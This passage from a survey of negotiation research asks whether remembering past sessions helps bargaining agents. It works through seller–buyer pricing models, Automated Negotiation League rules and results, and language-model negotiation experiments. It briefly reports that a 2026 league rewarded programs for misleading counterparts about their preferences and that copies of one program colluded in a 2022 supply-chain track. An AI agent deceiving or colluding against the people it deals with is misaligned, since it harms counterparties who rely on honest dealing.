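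3. To make every high-value buyer accept, the first price must leave it a gain of at least 6, so it can't be above 4. At 4, low-value buyers accept too. The seller makes 4, learns nothing, and asks for 10 in the second period, for a total of 4 + 5 = 9.
4. At a first price *p* between 4 and 10, only some high-value buyers can accept. If more than a third did, a refusal would push the probability of a high value below 40%, the price would fall to 4, and they would all prefer to refuse. With exactly a third accepting, the seller expects *p*/6 in the first period and 5 in the second. That is at most 6.67, even if *p* is 10.

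The seller therefore expects at most 9 if it remembers, compared with 10 if it forgets. A high-value buyer gains 6 instead of nothing if the seller remembers, which is worth 3 on average before the buyer's value is known. Social welfare also rises from 10 to 12, because a low-value buyer now gets the good in the first period.

The seller's loss from remembering grows with the length of the relationship. Over twelve months, a seller that forgets asks for 10 every time and expects to earn 60. A seller that remembers asks for 4 through November and 10 in December, and expects 11 × 4 + 5 = 49. It can't learn the buyer's value from the first eleven months of records, because a high-value buyer won't give up months of low prices by revealing it. Hart and Tirole found the same pattern for a patient buyer in a long relationship with a seller who can't commit to future prices.

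### When remembering pays

The loss disappears if the seller can promise in advance to ask for 10 in both periods. But memory still gains it nothing. Let *x* be the number of units that a low-value buyer gets over the two periods. That buyer pays at most 4*x*. A high-value buyer could copy its behaviour and gain at least 6*x*, so the seller can get no more than 20 − 6*x* from a high-value buyer. The average is

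½(4*x*) + ½(20 − 6*x*) = 10 − *x*

This is highest when *x* is zero, so the seller's best plan is to ask for 10 twice and ignore the history. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2005) reaches the same conclusion for a monopoly seller who can commit to its prices and faces rational buyers with constant valuations. The seller could set prices that separate high-value from low-value buyers, but doing so would never raise its profit. *Behavior-Based Price Discrimination and Customer Recognition* (Fudenberg and Villas-Boas, 2005) surveys the wider literature on firms that vary their terms according to customers' purchase histories.

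A reset can replace the promise, since a delegate can't exploit what it doesn't know. But the buyer has to believe the reset will happen. If every high-value buyer refuses a price of 10 in the first period because it wrongly expects a price of 4 in the second, the seller that forgets makes only 5. And if the buyer thinks the principal will use its own files to tell the next delegate what happened, the buyer will hide its value just as it would from a delegate that remembered.

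The result reverses if buyers don't think ahead. A high-value buyer then pays 10 in both periods, while a low-value buyer refuses 10 in the first and pays 4 in the second. The seller that remembers expects ½(20) + ½(4) = 12, 2 more than the seller that forgets. If only a share *n* of high-value buyers fail to think ahead, this strategy earns 4 + 8*n*, provided *n* is above a third. It beats forgetting only when *n* is above three quarters.

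A buyer's bounded delegate may be one of these short-sighted buyers, because its mandate covers a single deal. It has no reason to refuse a price of 9.90 today to get a lower one next month, and a seller that remembers will then ask for 9.90 again. The buyer can avoid this by giving the delegate a stricter mandate, such as "pay no more than 4 in January". Without such an instruction, a reset that would help a seller can be expensive for a buyer with a secret to protect.

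Memory also does no harm when fewer than 40% of buyers have the high value, because sellers with and without memory both ask for 4 twice and make 8. The earlier example with budgets of 55 and 63 is similar, because 55 is already the best price for a single deal. If that buyer thinks ahead, a seller that remembers makes no more than one that forgets.

Acquisti and Varian also consider sellers that can offer returning customers better service, sellers that can't commit to a pricing policy, and markets with competition. They find that sellers in these cases will generally profit from using purchase history. The seller in the two-period example is an exception, because it can't commit and earns less by remembering, but better service can change that result. Suppose the seller remembers how a returning buyer likes the goods packed, which makes the second purchase worth an extra *v* to either kind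 of buyer. If *v* is less than 2, the seller that remembers asks for 4 and then 10 + *v*, and expects 9 + *v*/2. A seller that forgets expects 10, so the two are equal when *v* reaches 2, and remembering is more profitable when *v* is higher. Information about packing helps both sides, so the buyer has no reason to hide it.

### How much history a strategy needs

Remembering more than a forgetful counterpart doesn't always give a seller an advantage. Press and Dyson (2012) proved this for one setting in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies That Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent*. If two players repeat the same game indefinitely and one of them looks only at the last round, any average score the other gets with a longer memory could also be reached with some strategy that looks only at the last round.

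The proof works by averaging. Let *s* be the outcome of the last round and *h* everything before it. The forgetful buyer chooses a move using *s* alone, while the seller uses both *s* and *h*. Over a long series, the seller makes a given move *y* after outcome *s* with an average frequency of

*q*(*y* | *s*) = Σ P(*y* | *s*, *h*) P(*h* | *s*), summed over all earlier histories *h*

A seller that ignores *h* and makes each move *y* at random with probability *q*(*y* | *s*) could replace the original seller without changing either side's average score. The buyer never reacted to *h*, so every combination of moves would follow *s* as often as before. For example, a seller that ships poor goods after every third month in which both sides dealt honestly would earn the same on average if it instead shipped them with probability one third after each such month.

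A delegate with no memory can still do much worse than one told about the previous round, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. Suppose a buyer alternates between accepting 58 one month and refusing anything above 50 the next. A seller who knows last month's price knows whether to ask for 58 or 50, while a fully reset delegate has to guess unless a line in its mandate gives that price.

Bargaining also tends to break the theorem's assumptions. Press and Dyson's players have the same moves and payoffs in every round, but a seller and buyer may argue about price in March, delivery dates in April and a damaged shipment in May. The delegate handling the May dispute may need to know what happened in March. Payoffs can change too, since a price of 50 earns the seller 7 when the cost is 43 but only 1 when it has risen to 49. The averaging argument also fails when the counterpart remembers more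 than one round, as many do. A buyer who has kept a year of emails, for example, can react to something from last summer.

Even where the theorem applies, it shows only that a good one-round strategy exists. The right frequencies depend on how the buyer behaves, and a seller may need many months of results to estimate them.

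## Automated negotiation leagues: does learning across sessions raise scores?

In the Automated Negotiation League, research teams submit programs and the organisers make them negotiate with each other. The league is part of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), which began in 2010 and also has contests for simulated factories and for programs that bargain with people. In the 2022 league, fifty sessions with the same counterpart took at most fifty minutes, while a seller and buyer who meet monthly would need more than four years. Contests between programs can therefore use many thousands of sessions to test whether memory helps.

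### How the rules on memory changed

In the competition's first three years, programs could not store anything between sessions. Renting recounts that the organisers allowed storage in 2013 but hid the counterparts' names. A program could learn how the field as a whole tended to bargain, but it couldn't recognise a counterpart that had held out against it before. The organisers withdrew the option in 2014.

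In 2017 the league again let programs use memory of past sessions, this time in negotiations where three programs had to reach a joint agreement. *ANAC 2017* (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2021) reports that each group met five times on the same scenario, with the same issues and preferences. Renting puts the number at six. The 2018 league had the same format, and ANAC (2018) lists what a program could see of its past sessions: who took part and in what order, what each offer was worth to the program itself, and the agreement reached. It could not see what the offers were worth to the others.

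These conditions favoured memory, since anything a program learned about the others' preferences still held in the next session. But PonPokoAgent, which won the 2017 prize for individual utility, used no information from earlier sessions. It averaged 0.75, on a scale where 1 is a program's best possible outcome. It picked one of five bargaining patterns at random at the start of each session, which made its behaviour hard for other programs to predict from earlier sessions. In one pattern it rejected anything worth less than about 0.9 until 99% of the time had passed, then lowered its minimum to about 0.7.

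The programs in second and third place did use their history. CaduceusDC16 raised its minimum after a good deal, so if it had been willing to take 0.6 and then got 0.8, it would refuse anything below 0.8 the next time. Rubick never aimed lower than the best offer it had received in earlier sessions, because its designer assumed that counterparts wouldn't think ahead. Both rules resemble the planners' ratchet, and a counterpart that thought ahead would avoid making a generous offer in the first session.

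The 2018 results don't clearly favour memory either. *ANAC 2018* (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2019) describes the winner on individual utility, AgreeableAgent2018, as learning the others' preferences during the current session. Beta One, in third place, used its history to adjust how selfish it was. AgentHerb won the social welfare prize by recording which offers each counterpart had accepted or rejected and using this to estimate how likely a new offer was to be accepted. Sontag, which learned nothing from past sessions and conceded early, came third for social welfare. When the organisers reran the contest with only the three social welfare winners, Sontag averaged 0.90 and AgentHerb 0.63.

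In 2021 the organisers tried a stricter design. Every program met every other on the same set of scenarios, so a program could have used what it learned from one counterpart against the next. To prevent this, the organisers let programs record data while they negotiated but read it only after everyone had finished with that scenario. Only eight teams entered, and only two of their programs learned across sessions, which Renting blames on the complicated procedure.

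The Automated Negotiation League (2022) had simpler rules. Each program had a 10-gigabyte directory where it could save any data. Programs had access to their counterparts' names, and no scenario came up twice. The Automated Negotiation League (2023) kept this design. ANAC (2023) lists Renting's ExploitAgent as that year's winner on individual utility, with a new version of MiCRO second. The ranking alone doesn't show how much memory helped either program.

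No league since then has allowed memory from one negotiation to the next. In ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2024* (2023), programs had access to their counterpart's preferences but not its reservation value, and they could not save anything between negotiations. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2025), in *[COMP24] The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC) 2024 Challenges and Results*, report that the 21 teams tried curve fitting, Bayesian methods and neural networks to estimate the reservation value during the session.

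ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2025* had programs negotiate a series of linked deals with different counterparts, such as buying ten items from several sellers. The buyer could remember earlier deals in the series but had to erase that memory before the next series began. ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* also banned saved information. It rewarded a program for good deals and for misleading its counterpart about its own preferences. If such a league allowed memory, a program that had been fooled once could carry that false picture of its counterpart's preferences into every later session. According to ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League* (2026), the organisers have not yet published the rules for 2027.

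### The 2022 league

The 2022 league is the most informative of these contests because Renting later ran its programs with and without memory. Nineteen valid programs took part, and 11 learned across sessions. In each round, every program negotiated once with each of the others. These sessions ran at the same time, and the next round started only when all of them had ended. According to *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition* (Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues, 2023), this gave all the programs comparable experience at the start of each round.

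After 50 rounds, the organisers erased all storage and replayed the tournament with each pair's preferences swapped, in case a scenario had favoured one side. They ran this procedure five times to award the prizes, for a total of 85,500 sessions. Renting's analysis used 25 runs, or 427,500 sessions.

The randomly generated scenarios had four to ten issues and roughly 200 to 10,000 possible outcomes. Each program had access only to its own preferences. A session lasted up to 60 seconds, and both programs scored zero if they failed to agree.

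Because preferences changed every time, programs couldn't reuse what they had learned about a counterpart's wishes or limits. They could use only what they had learned about how it bargained, such as how late it conceded. In the monthly trade, the buyer's budget may stay the same all year, and knowing it could be more useful than knowing the buyer's habits. The league's results may therefore understate the value of memory for parties who negotiate the same deal repeatedly.

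DreamTeam109Agent won the official contest on both individual utility and social welfare, though its average utility of 0.725 was only 0.001 above ChargingBoul's. LuckyAgent2022 came last with 0.301 and reached agreement in only a third of its sessions because of a bug in its learning mechanism. Programs without memory can't have this kind of bug. After its developers fixed it, LuckyAgent2022 came second in Renting's rerun with 0.724.

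### What the programs stored

Besides the percentage of outcomes it will accept from each counterpart, DreamTeam109Agent stores how fast the counterpart has replied in the past. The league limited sessions by time, not turns, so a program couldn't be sure how many offers were left. DreamTeam109Agent estimates this from the counterpart's speed and accepts any offer if the session is probably in its last round. If the resulting deal is bad, it raises that counterpart's percentage, which makes it more willing to accept a decent offer earlier in their next session.

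SuperAgent divides each session into time slots. For each slot, it saves the average value of the counterpart's offers to itself and an estimate of their average value to the counterpart. These averages become minimums in the next session. If a counterpart's offers in one slot were worth 0.6 to SuperAgent on average, SuperAgent demands at least 0.6 in that slot next time. Near the deadline, it also makes offers that exceed the counterpart's stored average, but at random, so that counterparts can't learn to wait for them.

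Tjaronchery10Agent starts by refusing to concede. If this hasn't worked after three sessions with a counterpart, it becomes slightly more willing to concede, and it can repeat this step later. In the monthly trade, a seller using it would insist on a high price from January to March and become slightly more willing to lower it in April only if the buyer hadn't given in.

*ChargingBoul* (Shymanski, 2025) describes an agent that stores two whole numbers about the counterpart's last session. The first is a count. The agent splits the list of the counterpart's offers in half, and if the later half contains more distinct offers than the earlier one, it adds one to the count and splits the later half again. It stops when the later half no longer contains more distinct offers. A high count means that the counterpart saved its new offers for the very end. The second number comes from the same procedure,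 but compares the offers' average value to the agent instead of the number of distinct offers.

If the first count is 5 or more, ChargingBoul expects the counterpart to concede late and plans to concede just as late. Otherwise, it uses the second count to separate counterparts that barely concede from those that concede steadily. It aims for a utility of about

*g*(*t*) = *m* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *t*^(1/*E*))

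where *t* is the share of the time that has passed, *m* is the lowest target and *E* controls how early the target falls. With the default values of *m* = 0.5 and *E* = 0.1, the target is still 0.83 when 90% of the time has gone. If the last session produced a first count of 7, ChargingBoul sets *E* to 0.05 and its target at the same point is 0.94.

The program in *LuckyAgent2022* (Ebrahimnezhad and Nassiri-Mofakham, 2022) tries different concession settings to find the ones that work best against each counterpart. It treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, like that of a gambler who must work out which of several slot machines pays best. A separate rule stops the learning so that the program doesn't fit its strategy too closely to a few past sessions.

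MiCRO works down its own list of outcomes, storing nothing and making no estimate of what its counterpart wants. When two copies of MiCRO negotiate, they always reach an efficient agreement, meaning no other outcome would be better for one side without being worse for the other.

### Scores with and without memory

The table compares the ordinary tournament with Renting's version, in which programs kept no memory between sessions. The utilities and agreement rates come from the ordinary tournament, and the ranks are based on individual utility.

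| Program | Learns across sessions | Utility | Agreement rate | Rank with memory | Rank with storage erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | yes | 0.739 | 0.891 | 1 | 1 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | yes | 0.724 | 0.814 | 2 | 4 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | yes | 0.721 | 0.945 | 3 | 17 |
| SuperAgent | yes | 0.721 | 0.812 | 4 | 2 |
| RGAgent | no | 0.707 | 0.886 | 5 | 3 |
| CompromisingAgent | yes | 0.698 | 0.953 | 6 | 6 |
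| LearningAgent | yes | 0.675 | 0.741 | 7 | 18 |
| Agent007 | no | 0.660 | 0.990 | 8 | 7 |
| AgentFO2 | yes | 0.647 | 0.873 | 9 | 5 |
| MiCROAgent | no | 0.640 | 0.709 | 10 | 14 |
| ProcrastinAgent | yes | 0.630 | 0.658 | 11 | 9 |
| PinarAgent | yes | 0.628 | 0.718 | 12 | 13 |
| ThirdAgent | no | 0.615 | 0.858 | 13 | 10 |
| BIUagent | no | 0.604 | 0.682 | 14 | 16 |
| Agent4410 | no | 0.593 | 0.900 | 15 | 11 |
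| AgentFish | no | 0.590 | 0.997 | 16 | 12 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | yes | 0.589 | 0.681 | 17 | 19 |
| GEAAgent | no | 0.577 | 0.814 | 18 | 15 |
| SmartAgent | yes | 0.551 | 0.574 | 19 | 8 |

When memory was allowed, the top four programs all learned across sessions. The 11 learners scored 0.666 on average and the eight others 0.623. Renting concludes that the learners clearly did better, but the gap of 0.043 is small compared with the 0.188 between the best and worst learners. A standard significance test (Welch's t-test) on the 19 programs' averages gives a p-value of about 0.1, so a gap of this size could be due to chance in which programs entered.

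The learners scored higher, but their counterparts averaged 0.591, compared with 0.726 for the counterparts of non-learners. Average social welfare was therefore lower in the learners' sessions, at 1.26 compared with 1.35. The learners also failed to agree more often, in 21% of sessions compared with 15%. Memory may not be the cause of these differences, since the teams that programmed their entries to learn may also have programmed them to bargain harder.

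With the storage erased, ChargingBoul still came first, and LuckyAgent2022 and SuperAgent stayed in the top four, so most of their advantage over the field must come from how they bargain within a session. Among the 11 learners, five ranked higher with memory than without it, four ranked lower, and two ranked the same. Memory lifted DreamTeam109Agent from 17th to 3rd and LearningAgent from 18th to 7th, but dropped SmartAgent from 8th to last.

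The large gains may overstate what memory is worth because, as Renting points out, some programs may have come to depend on their stored data. Tjaronchery10Agent, for example, treats every session as a first meeting if its memory is erased, so it never reaches the stage at which it starts to concede. It came last in that tournament, but nobody would design a negotiator without memory that way. First meetings made up only one session in 50 in the official contest, so its designers had little reason to make it good at them. Renting suggests that future leagues should also score programs on single encounters.

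A principal who wants a bounded delegate can choose a program built to work without memory. The best of these in 2022, RGAgent, scored 0.707 against a field that included 11 learners. That is 0.032 less than ChargingBoul scored, a smaller loss than one would expect from DreamTeam109Agent's fall of 14 places.

Renting also erased every program's memory at once, so a program's change in rank reflects both the loss of its own memory and its counterparts' loss of theirs. Erasing one program's memory at a time would separate the two effects. Outside the league, *Learning a Latent Representation of the Opponent in Automated Negotiation* describes a program that stores what it learns about counterparts for future sessions and scores higher than a baseline. But the program also uses a newer training method, so memory may not be the reason for its higher score.

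Six of the eight non-learners ranked lower when their counterparts could remember earlier sessions. The other two ranked higher: MiCRO rose from 14th to 10th and BIUagent from 16th to 14th. These two also had the lowest agreement rates among the non-learners. Counterparts with memory may have learned to concede to stubborn programs and hold out against generous ones. The evidence is only suggestive, because a program can also lose places when others improve. If the pattern holds, a principal who uses an agent without memory against a counterpart that has it should give the agent a firm mandate.

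### More rounds and different opponents

Because fifty sessions might be too few to show how well a learning program can do, Renting ran a tournament of 1,000 rounds, or 342,000 sessions, and tracked each program's average over the most recent 100 rounds. The learners' scores varied more than the others'. Most of the change came before round 400, and scores were fairly stable after that, although programs still changed rank. One learner, AgentFO2, which classifies its counterparts by how their offers vary and sets its minimum from past sessions, got noticeably worse as the rounds went on.

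A negotiator that makes one deal a month with a particular supplier would take 33 years to complete 400 rounds, so it would remain in the unstable early period for as long as it was in use.

The ranking also depends on who else takes part. Renting worked out the results for all 524,268 possible groups of two or more of the 19 programs, and each program came first in some of them. A program that concedes can win against programs that never give way, because those programs make no deals with each other, while a stubborn program wins when the others concede easily. ChargingBoul came first in Renting's full tournament, but Shymanski reports that it finished tenth, with an average of 0.62, when another research team tested it against a different set of programs. In the dissertation's summary, Renting concludes that no single measure ranks negotiating programs reliably, especially programs whose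 behaviour keeps changing as they learn.

### If principals could choose their negotiator

A tournament average treats every counterpart as equally likely. Few principals would use SmartAgent after seeing the results, so a good score against it matters little. Renting therefore analysed a game in which two principals each choose one of the 19 programs to bargain for them. The payoffs are the average scores for each pairing over 2,500 sessions. Since both principals might choose the same program, Renting reran the tournament with each program also playing against a copy of itself.

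A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither principal can gain by switching alone. It is an equilibrium for both principals to choose MiCRO, which stores nothing, and also for both to choose SuperAgent, which learns. Each score in this table is for the program in that row when it negotiates with the program in that column.

| | Against MiCRO | Against SuperAgent |
|---|---|---|
| MiCRO | 0.820 | 0.657 |
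| SuperAgent | 0.607 | 0.767 |

If the other principal uses MiCRO, the best reply is also MiCRO, which scores 0.820. The next best of the other 18 programs is ChargingBoul, at 0.764. The best reply to SuperAgent is likewise SuperAgent, at 0.767. Both pairings are therefore equilibria, and both principals score higher in the MiCRO one, even though MiCRO came only tenth in the tournament. ChargingBoul won the tournament, but two principals using it are not in equilibrium, because either could raise its score from 0.809 to 0.822 by switching to MiCRO.

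The same numbers show when a principal should change programs. Suppose a share *x* of counterparts use MiCRO and the rest use SuperAgent. The expected scores are:

- with MiCRO, 0.820*x* + 0.657(1 − *x*)
- with SuperAgent, 0.607*x* + 0.767(1 − *x*)

A principal does equally well with MiCRO and SuperAgent when about 34% of counterparts use MiCRO, and better with MiCRO when the share is higher. At 34%, both programs score 0.712, which is less than either would score if everyone used it. This was the best of the 21 equilibria Renting found in which principals choose between programs at random.

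These results only partly support the argument that competition will favour negotiators that remember. If every firm used SuperAgent, a single firm that switched to MiCRO would lose 0.11 per session. But a firm would also lose by switching to any of the 11 learners if everyone else used MiCRO. Either arrangement could last, and principals would earn more if everyone used MiCRO, which has no memory.

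This result assumes that principals choose only among these 19 programs, know all the scores, and choose perfectly. A new program might beat MiCRO. Renting's random scenarios may also favor MiCRO. In about a third of them, two copies of MiCRO would reach the highest possible social welfare just by following their lists, and Renting doesn't know how often this would happen in real negotiations.

Simple programs also did well in ANAC's supply-chain league, where programs run factories that trade with one another day after day and so have many chances to study their partners. Several of the 2024 entries modelled their counterparts, but Aydoğan and colleagues note that the winners of both tracks ignored counterparts' behaviour. One winner chose the combination of offers that came closest to the quantity it needed, and the other used a textbook stock-control method. The margins were narrow, however.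 In the simpler track, the winner scored 1.088, and two programs that modelled their counterparts tied for third with 1.080.

In 2022, the same league had a track that allowed copies of one program to collude. Aydoğan and colleagues report that M5, one of only two entries, made 0.7% more profit with collusion than without it. Its copies shared a designer and a strategy, so they didn't need past deals to build trust, and erasing memory would do little to stop that kind of collusion.

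### Weak counterparts and stubborn ones

Renting explains MiCRO's two very different results by saying that it does well against strong programs but fails to exploit weak ones, or fails to reach agreements with them. Renting therefore suggests that learning helps mainly when there are weak counterparts to exploit, and that learners may lose their advantage if only strong ones remain.

The scores for individual pairings support the part about failed agreements much better than the part about exploitation. Against the five other programs with the highest agreement rates, MiCRO averaged 0.897 and ChargingBoul, the tournament winner, averaged 0.861, so MiCRO did at least as well against easy counterparts. It did worse against five programs with low agreement rates (SmartAgent, ProcrastinAgent, Tjaronchery10Agent, BIUagent and PinarAgent), averaging 0.305 to ChargingBoul's 0.565. These five pairings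 account for nearly three quarters of the gap between the two programs' total scores.

MiCRO concedes only when its counterpart makes a new offer, so it gets stuck when the counterpart stops making them. A seller that remembered the last failed session could give way sooner. DreamTeam109Agent does this by raising the percentage of outcomes it will accept. It came first in the scenarios where the two sides' interests conflicted most, but seventh in those where they conflicted least.

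A program can also deal with stubborn counterparts without remembering them. RGAgent, which stores nothing, averaged 0.582 against the same five programs, slightly more than ChargingBoul.

Renting's prediction that learners would lose their advantage in a stronger field is still plausible, because the five stubborn programs all finished 11th or lower and informed principals would avoid them. Real counterparts may still include poor negotiators, because a seller can't replace a difficult buyer and many firms keep dealing with customers who bargain badly. For such a seller, the league's results suggest looking first for a delegate that concedes at the right time, and then considering whether it needs a memory.

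## Language-model negotiators: do they use what earlier deals taught them?

The learning programs in the 2022 league used their memories in ways their designers had fixed in advance, such as raising a percentage after a bad session. A language model can read the transcript of every past session and pick out what is relevant without such rules, but experiments so far give little evidence that having the transcripts is enough to make it bargain better. Models do improve when the software around them makes specific use of the history. But few experiments compare the same agent with and without memory of earlier sessions, and their results are mixed.

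### No single best strategy

Liu and colleagues prove that no single strategy in their bargaining games does best against every counterpart, so a negotiator can gain by studying the one it faces. Suppose the seller moves first and can send any of 1,000 messages with its price. Whatever strategy it follows, there is at least one message it sends with a probability of no more than 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that the buyer accepts any price up to 63 if it comes with that message, and otherwise walks away. A seller who knew this would send the message with a price of 63 and make the full profit of 20. A seller following the original strategy can expect at most 20/1,000, or 0.02.

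The proof shows that information about a counterpart can be very valuable, but not that an agent can get it in time. This buyer does little real negotiating. The seller has to find the one right message, which might take 83 years at one try a month.

Liu and colleagues got a similar result in a more realistic test. They gave models one of seven sets of instructions, which told them to be cunning and insulting, to beg, to be rational, to be fair, to be emotional, to repay the counterpart's behaviour in kind, or to list several strategies and pick one. No set did best against all the others.

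### Access to the history

Liu and colleagues then had two copies of Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash play the price game 20 times for each of the 49 pairings of the seven sets of instructions. Before each session, each model received the earlier prices and its own rewards, along with a prompt to reflect on past sessions and improve. In most pairings, the average reward was about the same in the last five sessions as in the first five.

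This experiment has two weaknesses as a test of memory. Both models could read the history, and one side's gain is the other's loss, so their rewards would also have stayed level if both had learned equally well. And neither model played without the history, so the experiment can't show whether a model would have done worse without it. It does show that having the history rarely gave either side a growing advantage.

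### Fictitious play and regret

Liu and colleagues adapted fictitious play, an old method from game theory, to make better use of the history. A player counts how often the counterpart has made each move, assumes it will keep making them at the same rates, and chooses the best reply.

Suppose the buyer is in a hurry in some months and will pay 58, while in others it is patient and will pay no more than 52. With costs of 43, the seller makes 15 from a deal at 58 and 9 from a deal at 52. If the buyer was in a hurry in six of the past eight months, the seller estimates a 0.75 probability that it is in a hurry now. Asking for 58 is then worth 0.75 × 15 = 11.25 on average, more than the certain 9 from asking for 52. If the buyer was in a hurry in only four of the eight months, asking for 58 is worth only 7.5 on average, so the seller should ask for 52.

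In the "smooth" version that Liu and colleagues use, the player adds a small random amount to each of its estimates before comparing them. This makes its choices harder to predict and exploit. The random amounts shrink as sessions accumulate.

Regret measures how well such a method works. It is what the best fixed choice would have earned against the counterpart's actual moves, minus what the player earned. In the eight months above, always asking for 58 would have earned 6 × 15 = 90 and always asking for 52 would have earned 72, so a seller who earned 80 has a regret of 10.

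With smooth fictitious play, expected regret over *T* sessions grows no faster than a constant times √*T*. If that limit is 10 after 25 sessions, it is 20 after 100 and 40 after 400. The limit per session falls from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1, so halving it takes four times as many sessions. For a seller and buyer who meet monthly, going from 25 sessions to 100 takes more than six years.

The guarantee holds whatever the counterpart does, but regret is measured only against the moves the counterpart actually made. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, if the buyer punishes cheating forever, a seller who always cheats makes 5 in the first month and 1 in every later month. That seller has no regret, because no fixed choice would have earned more against those same moves. Yet an honest seller would have made 3 every month, because the buyer would never have started punishing. A negotiator can therefore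 have low regret and still have managed the relationship badly.

Fictitious play also assumes that a player sees the counterpart's move no matter what the player does. But in bargaining, a buyer who accepts a price of 52 doesn't reveal whether it would have paid 58.

### Rehearsing against a model of the counterpart

Negotiators who write freely almost never repeat a message word for word, so an agent can't simply count past moves. It can't compare every possible reply either. Liu and colleagues replace the counting and the comparison with extra work by language models. At each of its turns, the agent does the following:

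1. It summarises the past sessions and considers what they suggest.
2. It lists five strategies and drafts an offer and message for each.
3. A second language model reads the same history, describes the counterpart's habits and plays the counterpart. For each draft, the agent and this stand-in act out the rest of the session.
4. The agent sends the draft that earned the most in rehearsal.

For example, a seller might draft one message that keeps the price at 58 and another that lowers it to 53. If the buyer has usually conceded around the eighth turn, the stand-in should do the same, and keeping the price at 58 will do better in the rehearsal.

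When the counterpart's likely reply is unclear, the stand-in is instructed to assume the one that is best for the agent. This encourages the agent to try new moves, though it could also cause some early talks to fail.

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an inaccurate stand-in for the buyer can mislead the agent. If the stand-in's reply differs from the real buyer's with a probability of at most 2% at each of the buyer's five turns, the expected reward for any plan can be wrong by at most 10% of the maximum, or 2 out of 20 in the price game. At 20% a turn, the limit reaches the full 20 and guarantees nothing.

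The next table shows how much each method improved on the same model replying directly. The counterpart was always Gemini-2.5-Flash. "Longer thinking" lets the model reason for longer before replying. "Picking a draft" has a model choose among several drafts by judgement, without rehearsing them. Llama doesn't have a longer-thinking mode.

| Model | Role | Longer thinking | Picking a draft | Rehearsal |
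|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | buyer | +2.02 ± 1.39 | +0.68 ± 1.56 | +3.02 ± 1.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | seller | −1.47 ± 2.05 | +2.06 ± 1.75 | +2.80 ± 2.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | trader, moving first | +27.45 ± 6.18 | +20.69 ± 7.19 | +30.65 ± 6.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | trader, moving second | −0.71 ± 1.16 | +1.56 ± 0.40 | +1.92 ± 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | buyer | −0.42 ± 0.94 | +4.06 ± 1.62 | +10.04 ± 2.03 |
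| Qwen3 | seller | +11.18 ± 2.00 | +18.10 ± 1.97 | +18.54 ± 2.46 |
| Qwen3 | trader, moving first | −7.17 ± 5.15 | −0.05 ± 5.94 | +8.95 ± 6.23 |
| Qwen3 | trader, moving second | +16.89 ± 4.80 | +24.66 ± 2.85 | +29.65 ± 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 | buyer | – | −1.82 ± 1.88 | +4.80 ± 1.68 |
| Llama 3.3 | seller | – | +10.64 ± 2.44 | +14.74 ± 3.13 |
| Llama 3.3 | trader, moving first | – | −3.84 ± 6.41 | +13.27 ± 4.84 |
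| Llama 3.3 | trader, moving second | – | +9.55 ± 5.88 | +6.08 ± 5.83 |

Liu and colleagues don't state the units, so these figures are better for comparing methods than for working out how much of the 20 each one won. Rehearsal improved on the baseline in all 12 cases. It also beat picking a draft in 11, but the two methods' margins overlap in eight of the 12.

### Memory or extra computation?

Some of these gains come from computation that has little to do with the counterpart. As a seller, Qwen3 gained 18.10 from picking a draft and only 0.44 more from rehearsal. When Claude moved first in the trading game, it gained 27.45 from longer thinking, compared with 30.65 from rehearsal.

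Rehearsal also uses many more tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In a separate test with Gemini, rehearsing four drafts raised the reward by 12.13 ± 5.86 and used about 11 times as many tokens as the baseline. Rehearsing ten drafts raised the reward by 12.73 ± 5.43, hardly any more, and used about 29 times as many tokens as the baseline.

The baseline could also read past sessions, so the table compares agents that differ in how they use the history and in how much computation they use. It can't show what an agent would lose if its principal erased the history.

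Another test by Liu and colleagues gives better evidence that the history helped. They checked whether the draft that did best in rehearsal would also have done best against the real counterpart, and this was true more often as sessions accumulated. The number of drafts stayed the same, so the growing history is the most likely reason. But 15 transcripts of one buyer also show how the game tends to go, which may explain some of the improvement. Giving the agent transcripts from a different buyer would show how much depends on knowing this one.

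The buyer also gained when the seller's cost changed before every session, but those gains could have come from knowing the seller's habits, from general practice or from extra computation.

In the trading game, where a good swap benefits both parties, social welfare was highest when both agents used the method, so one side's gains didn't simply come at the other's expense.

Liu and colleagues also asked the models to do the whole procedure, including the rehearsals, in one long chain of reasoning. This did worse than separate rehearsals in 11 of the 12 cases. Newer models have superseded all of those in these experiments. Stronger models might be able to do the procedure in a single chain, and might also learn more from a plain list of past prices.

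### Repeat orders by newer models

Fan and colleagues' simulation of a year of shopkeeping offers some evidence on newer models. They ran 18 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, through the year five times each.

Because an honest supplier's floor stays fixed, Fan and colleagues measured how far each repeat order exceeded the best price the agent had already paid that supplier for the same item. An agent that pays 57, then 54, then 50 never overpays by this measure. One that pays the same prices in reverse overpays by 4 and then by 7. They divided each agent's average overpayment by the average after randomly shuffling the order of its prices. A ratio below 1 means that prices tended to improve over time, and above 1 that they tended to get worse.

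Only two of the 18 models scored below 1. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, made by the team that built the benchmark, scored 0.834, and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.918. The median was 1.369. Sixteen models also captured a smaller share of the available bargaining range in the second half of the year than in the first.

Fan and colleagues suggest several possible reasons but can't separate their effects. The agents lose old conversations over the year, and using their notes made up only 2.1% of their actions. A less worrying explanation is that each message to a supplier takes 30 minutes of a ten-hour simulated day, so an agent with four busy shops may have more useful work to do than haggling over a familiar item.

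The main results include no run with the notes switched off. The closest case is Qwen3.5-Plus, which wrote no notes in its five runs and had the worst ratio, 1.860. But it was also the weakest shopkeeper overall and went bankrupt four times, so its lack of notes may not explain the ratio. GPT-5.5 used its notes most often and still had a ratio of 1.043, about the same as a random order.

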